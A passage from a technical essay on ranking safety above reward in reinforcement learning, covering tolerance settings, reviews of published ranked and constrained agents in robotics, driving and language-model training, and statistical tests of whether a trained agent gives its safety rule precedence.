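1. State the total loss per run, without discounting. Suppose the hospital accepts three more contaminations per thousand runs than the safest policy would cause, which is a slack of 0.003.
2. Divide it by the largest number of decisions in a run at which the actions differ in risk. The choice of route is one decision, so the allowance for each decision is 0.003. If the robot passed three such corners, it would be 0.001.
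3. Set τ to half of this allowance, here 0.0015, and train until every risk estimate is within a quarter of it, here 0.00075.
4. Decide whether τ should stay where it is or shrink.

The fractions in the third step allow for estimation errors in both directions. If every estimate is within e of the true value, two equally safe actions can appear to differ by up to 2e, so τ must be at least 2e to keep them tied. An action can also look safer than it is, so one that is up to τ + 2e worse than the best may pass. That means τ + 2e must not exceed the allowance. Both conditions hold when e is a quarter of the allowance and τ is half. The robot then keeps W, X and Y, rejects Z, and takes Y.

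The required precision limits how many decisions the method can handle. If the robot estimates risk by counting violations, it needs between 70,000 and 80,000 runs on each of W, X and Y to bring two standard errors below 0.00075. It can reject Z on a much rougher estimate, because Z's risk is far above the others. If the robot instead makes a new steering choice at each of 500 steps, and every choice affects the risk, the allowance for each decision falls to 0.000006 and the number of runs grows by a factor of 250,000, to almost 18 billion. An agent that shares experience between states can manage with fewer runs, but no plausible saving would bring the number down to a practical level.

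The designer then has two options. One is to have the agent make fewer risky decisions, for example by choosing a route once and leaving the steering to a fixed controller. The other is to apply the slack to the whole policy, as policy-gradient methods do when they hold the safety objective near its recorded best value. The tolerance then covers a whole run and does not need to be divided, but it should still apply to the undiscounted cost. In the corridor, a slack of 0.01 on the cost discounted at 0.99 allows the last 24 shortcuts, whose undiscounted cost is 0.024.

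A tolerance that represents an accepted loss should stay constant, but one that only absorbs estimation errors should shrink as the estimates improve, so that the agent approaches the strict ranking. It must shrink more slowly than the errors do. After 10,000 runs on each of routes W and X, their estimated risks typically differ by about 0.0014, and a tolerance of 0.004 keeps both routes. After a million runs, the typical difference is 0.00014. If the tolerance fell inversely with the number of runs, it would be 0.00004, and the filter would drop one of the routes nearly four times in five. If it fell inversely with the fourth root of the number of runs, it would be about 0.0013, and both routes would stay.

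Skalse and colleagues conjecture that tying the tolerance to how fast the Q-values are changing would give a formal guarantee that holds with high probability, but did not pursue this because of the added complexity. Their policy-gradient method has the opposite requirement. Its tolerance exists to satisfy Slater's condition, and the proof assumes that the tolerance shrinks faster than the policy's learning rate for the lowest-ranked objective. A tolerance schedule that suits one method could therefore be wrong for the other.

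### What remains of the ranking

Measuring the slack from the best attainable value matters because comparing policies in pairs can produce a cycle with no best policy. Suppose the designer treated any two risks within 0.002 of each other as equal, and three routes had risks of 0.010, 0.0115 and 0.013 and rewards of 40, 60 and 80. The third route would beat the second on reward, and the second would beat the first on reward, but the first would beat the third on safety. With a slack of 0.002 from the lowest risk, only the first two routes qualify, and the robot takes the second because its reward is higher.

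The drawback is that the choice now depends on routes the robot doesn't use, because the reference point changes when the environment gets worse as well as when it improves. If the hospital closes the first of these routes, the lowest risk rises to 0.0115, the third route qualifies, and the robot switches to it. In the original example, a robot with a slack of 0.002 never takes W or X, but closing both raises R\* to 0.011 and the limit to 0.013, and the share of Z rises from 2.6% to 5.1%.

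A designer who wants only the improvements can combine a slack δ with a threshold T:

limit = the smaller of R\* + δ and T, but never below R\*

With δ = 0.002 and T = 0.012, the limit falls to 0.007 when every risk halves. It stays at 0.012 when the hospital closes W and X. When every risk doubles, the limit rises to 0.020, the new minimum risk, and the robot takes X. Unlike a fixed budget of 0.012, this limit always leaves the robot a policy to follow.

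Within the limit, the robot gives up safety for any gain in reward, however small, as it did when it added Z for a quarter of a point. It won't exceed the limit for any reward, and multiplying every reward by ten changes neither the limit nor the policy. When there are several rules, they keep their order of priority. In the fire door example, the planner used the slack on contamination to protect the door before it considered deliveries, and it could then increase the task reward only within the slack that remained after both rules.

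## Testing whether the rule takes precedence in a trained agent

Even if the designer ranks the objectives correctly and sets a sensible tolerance, the trained agent can still break the rule for reward, because training may stop short of the optimum. Most published experiments compare methods by how well they combine safety and reward. Testing precedence is narrower and means checking whether the agent's risk is the lowest attainable, and whether it stays there when breaking the rule earns more reward.

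### Ranked agents against constrained agents

In 2022, Skalse and colleagues compared three ranked agents with three constrained ones. LDQN filters actions using value estimates from a neural network, while LA2C and LPPO are policy-gradient methods. Of the constrained agents, RCPO caps the expected cost, AproPO keeps both cost and reward within set ranges, and VaR_AC caps the probability of a high cost. Each method trained ten times in each environment:

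| Environment | Ranked agents | Constrained agents |
|---|---|---|
| CartSafe: balance a pole on a cart, with a cost for leaving a safe region | All quite safe. LDQN earned the most reward of the safer agents, LA2C and LPPO the least | RCPO and AproPO quite safe, with rewards in between. VaR_AC struggled |
| GridNav: reach a goal on a grid with unsafe squares, where one move in ten goes in a random direction | LDQN was the safest but earned nothing. LA2C and LPPO earned the most | RCPO and VaR_AC about as safe as LA2C and LPPO, with less reward. AproPO did badly on both |
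| Intersection: drive through dense traffic, with 10 points for arriving and a cost of 1 per collision | About as many collisions as a random agent. LA2C earned among the most | About as many collisions as a random agent. RCPO earned among the most |

CartSafe is the easiest environment to judge, because some policies earn a high reward there without ever leaving the safe region, and an optimal policy under strict priority would do the same. LDQN sometimes left the safe region, which violates precedence. LA2C and LPPO stayed inside it but earned little reward, which is suboptimal but doesn't violate precedence.

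In GridNav, LDQN mostly stayed near the start square, which may be the correct behavior under the ranking. If every route to the goal passes close enough to an unsafe square for a random move to land on it, staying put is safer, and no reward justifies leaving. In that case LA2C and LPPO, which look best in the comparison, broke the priority. If a risk-free route exists, LDQN failed to find it. Determining which is true requires knowing the lowest attainable cost.

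In the Intersection environment, Skalse and colleagues conclude that when the first objective is too hard, the ranked algorithms "fail gracefully" by optimising the second. If no policy could collide less often than a random one, all policies tie on safety, and pursuing reward is what the ranking requires. If a safer policy exists and the agents didn't find it, their safety estimates were too poor to distinguish between actions, so the task reward determined almost all their choices. The agent then behaves like one with no safety rule. Its cost and reward look the same in both cases, but the safety rule takes precedence only in the first.

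For a real car, the second case is also the dangerous one, since the agent gets better at entering traffic without getting any safer. A ranking doesn't specify when the agent should refuse the task. A designer who wants such a limit has to add it, for example by not deploying any agent whose measured risk is above a fixed level. The budget offered little protection either, because RCPO's limit was an average cost of 1 per run, which every policy meets if a run ends at the first collision.

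LPPO, the PPO variant with several timescales, did worse in later tests by Qiu and colleagues. It cut through the obstacle in their one-goal map and in both of their two-goal maps. In the two-goal maps, it scored −10 on avoiding the obstacle, where 0 is best, and earned 753 and 785 on the more important goal. Qiu and colleagues' own method avoided the obstacle but earned less on that goal.

### Learning from recorded data

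LexiSafe, the method of Yang and colleagues for learning from recorded runs, has a guarantee that shows what kind of priority it gives to safety. With high probability, the expected cost of its safety-trained policy is at most

κ + O( c · √(C · W · L · log W) / ((1 − γ)² · √N) )

Here κ is the designer's cost limit, c the largest cost of a single step, W the number of weights in the network, L its number of layers and N the number of recorded steps. C measures coverage, meaning how much more often the learned policy may visit a situation than the recordings do. More data shrinks the second term, and quadrupling C doubles it.

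The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.995, as in the experiments, 1/(1 − γ)² is 40,000, so reducing the second term to one unit of cost takes on the order of 1.6 billion recorded steps, not counting the factors for coverage and network size. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds may be loose and that coverage is difficult to check. More importantly for precedence, the bound starts from κ, so it cannot be used to detect avoidable cost below that limit.

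The benchmark results show the same thing. Yang and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated robot tasks, training five agents per task and evaluating them over 250 runs in total. They divide each cost by κ, so any value below 1 counts as safe. Averaging the results over the 12 tasks gives:

| Method | Approach | Tasks within the limit | Mean reward | Mean cost (limit = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
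| LexiSafe | Lowers cost, then raises reward, in one network | 12 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| LSPC-O | Separate models for safety and reward | 12 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| FISOR | Treats safety as a hard constraint | 12 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| BC-Safe | Imitates only the safe recordings | 9 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| CPQ | Penalises actions unlike the recorded ones | 7 | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| COptiDICE | Reweights the recorded data | 4 | 0.52 | 2.45 |

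LexiSafe earns the highest reward of the methods that stay within the cost limit, but it ranks below FISOR under strict precedence because FISOR had a lower cost on all 12 tasks. Yang and colleagues call FISOR overly conservative and ignore differences between costs below 1, which amounts to scoring the methods against a budget. LexiSafe also behaves like a budgeted agent, using more than half of its allowance.

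A second version handles several ranked costs, and Yang and colleagues tested it on simulated driving with a cost for crashes and a cost for speeding. They trained the agent once with crashes ranked first and once with speeding ranked first. Both times it brought the top cost within its limit, then the other, and then raised its reward. Agents trained on a weighted sum, with crash weights from 10 to 5,000, never became as safe. This is good evidence that phased training is easier to tune than weights, but weaker evidence that the top-ranked rule takes precedence. The agent could meet both limits at once, in which case the order makes no difference, so a test of the order needs two rules that conflict.

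### Driving with ranked objectives

Li and Czarnecki's *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) ranks valid lane changes first, then safety, then traffic rules, and finally comfort and speed. Its safety signal is −1 for a collision and also whenever another vehicle is less than three seconds from impact and getting closer, so the safety priority covers close calls as well as crashes.

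Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in a paper that is also called *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, although it is unrelated to the one by Shakerinava and colleagues. Their agent learns to cross junctions without traffic lights or signs in the CARLA driving simulator. Its ranking is safety (no collisions and no leaving the road), then keeping a distance from hazards, lane keeping, progress and comfort. For each objective it estimates the whole distribution of returns and compares actions by these distributions, within a tolerance. They trained each agent with three random seeds and tested it three times on junctions it had not seen:

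| Agent | Collisions in light, medium and dense traffic | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the objectives | 25%, 47%, 54% | 74%, 51%, 43% |
| Ranking used in training and in driving | 18%, 31%, 35% | 82%, 68%, 64% |
| Ranking used in driving only | 14%, 28%, 34% | 82%, 65%, 61% |

Abouelazm and colleagues call the second agent their best configuration, and it completed the most trips. But the third agent did better on the top-ranked objective, even if trips that ended off the road are also counted. The differences are within about one or two standard deviations.

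Ranking clearly beat the weighted sum in this study, but the result doesn't show strict precedence. Safety and progress mostly favor the same behavior, because an agent that collides doesn't finish its trip. Where they conflict, the tolerance matters. A car that stopped before the junction would presumably collide in far fewer than a third of its runs, but Abouelazm and colleagues introduced the tolerance partly to prevent cars from standing still.

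### Language models with safety ranked first

In *SPA*, Huang, Wang and Zhang (2025) train a language model to put harmlessness before helpfulness. The model writes several answers to a risky question, scores each for harmlessness and helpfulness, and writes an improved answer. After filtering out unreliable scores, the researchers pair the answers and mark the more harmless one in each pair as preferred, or the more helpful one if both are equally harmless. The model then learns to favour the preferred answers.

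They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 300 prompts from each of two safety datasets and tested it on 500, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Training | SafeRLHF: harmless / helpful | WildGuard: harmless / helpful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.62 / 5.23 | 8.22 / 6.09 |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred answers only | 9.68 / 5.57 | 9.79 / 3.20 |
| SPA | 9.90 / 7.14 | 8.85 / 6.22 |

On SafeRLHF, SPA beat both alternatives on helpfulness and harmlessness. On WildGuard, plain fine-tuning was much more harmless and much less helpful, perhaps because the model refused more often. It therefore ranks first on WildGuard if harmlessness takes strict priority. It also ranks first under the combined score that Huang and colleagues use elsewhere to compare methods, a weighted average in which harmlessness counts 5, 10 or 20 times as much as helpfulness, since any weight above about 3.2 puts it ahead.

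The way SPA weights its training pairs may explain part of this. Each pair's weight depends on the difference between the two answers' total scores. Suppose one answer scores 9 for harmlessness and 5 for helpfulness, and another scores 8 and 6. The ranking puts the first answer higher, but both total 14, so the pair gets a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from it. The model learns precedence from pairs in which one answer is more harmless and the other more helpful, and these pairs get the least weight.

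*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained agents first for safety and then for helpfulness. The safety training lasted, but across all training set-ups, safer agents were less helpful, and a linear fit explained 77% of the variation. The paper leaves open whether the helpfulness training was ineffective. If it was, the lasting safety is little evidence of priority, because the helpfulness training did not compete with it.

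### A direct test of precedence

None of these studies tests precedence directly. The procedure below is inferred from the formulations' definitions, not taken from a published protocol.

1. Train several agents on the cost alone. The lowest risk among them estimates R\*.
2. Train the agent under test on both objectives and compare its risk with that estimate.
3. Raise the reward for the behaviour that breaks the rule, leave the cost unchanged, train again, and measure the risk again.

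The estimate in the first step needs fresh runs. Suppose ten agents have all learned to take X, with a true risk of 0.010, and the hospital measures each over 5,000 runs. By chance, the lowest of the ten measurements will average about 0.008, so an agent that matches R\* will seem to take avoidable risks. The hospital should pick the best agent and measure it again on new runs. If a simplified version of the environment is small enough, the designer can also compute R\* exactly and see how close training comes. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, exact planning beat the learning agent in all but one environment.

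The third step separates the formulations even when their risks start out nearly equal. Suppose route Z earned only 80 points instead of 100, less than Y's 90, and the hospital then raised it to 200:

| Formulation | Risk when Z earns 80 | Risk when Z earns 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Ranking with a slack of 0.002 on the whole policy | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Budget of 0.02 | 0.011 | 0.020 |
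| Penalty of 1,000 per violation | 0.011 | 0.050 |

Before the change, the slack, budget and penalty methods are indistinguishable, because the robot has no reward to gain by going beyond Y. Afterwards, the strictly ranked optimum is the same, but the risk under the slack and budget methods has risen to their caps. The penalty method has no cap. The designer can also find an agent's tolerance in practice, whatever its settings, by raising the reward in stages until the risk stops rising.

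The robot has to train again after each change, because a finished policy no longer responds to reward. An agent that never discovers route Z will pass even if the rule doesn't take precedence, so the test also needs a control agent that is trained on the reward alone and does take route Z. If the ranked agent's risk does rise, the cause may be the formulation or a failure of training, such as a larger reward overwhelming the safety signal, but either way the agent doesn't give the rule precedence.

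### How many runs the test needs

For two policies with risks p and q, the number of runs needed on each is about

n = 7.85 · (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / (p − q)²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Against a policy with a risk of 0.010:

| Risk of the other policy | Runs needed on each policy |
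|---|---|
| 0.011 | 163,000 |
| 0.012 | 43,000 |
| 0.020 | 2,300 |
| 0.050 | 280 |

A robot that makes 200 deliveries a day would need more than two years on each policy to tell 0.011 from 0.010. Raising the reward in the third step helps here too, because it moves the budgeted robot from 0.011 to 0.020, and telling 0.020 from 0.010 takes about one-seventieth as many runs.

The designer can reduce the number of runs further by replaying the same chance events for both policies in a simulator. If Y fails in every run where X fails, and in one more run per thousand, only the extra failures matter, and about 7,800 paired runs are enough. Counting close calls, as Li and Czarnecki's safety signal does, gives more events to compare. But an agent can have fewer close calls without having fewer crashes, so the designer would have to check that the two rise and fall together.

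A policy can pass many test runs without breaking the rule and still have a risk of breaking it. If it breaks the rule in none of n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its risk per run is about 3/n. After 300 clean runs, the risk could still be 0.01, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million clean runs. A robot on route Y has a one-in-three chance of completing 100 deliveries without a single contamination. The same reasoning applies to training. If ten trained agents all pass, up to about a quarter of future training runs could still produce an agent that fails.

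For a budget d, the designer can require the upper confidence limit on the measured risk to stay below d. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) tests its language models this way, after training them under a deliberately pessimistic cost limit. The pessimism is necessary because an agent that uses its whole budget will usually fail the test. If the hospital sets d = 0.02 and observes a risk of 0.018 over 5,000 runs, the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 0.021, so the agent fails.

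A ranked agent has no fixed risk limit to stay below, and no finite number of runs can show that its risk equals R\*. A test can only show that any excess over R\* is smaller than a margin the designer chooses. With a margin of 0.001 and a true excess of zero, this takes about 122,000 runs on each policy, at the same power and a one-sided 5% level.
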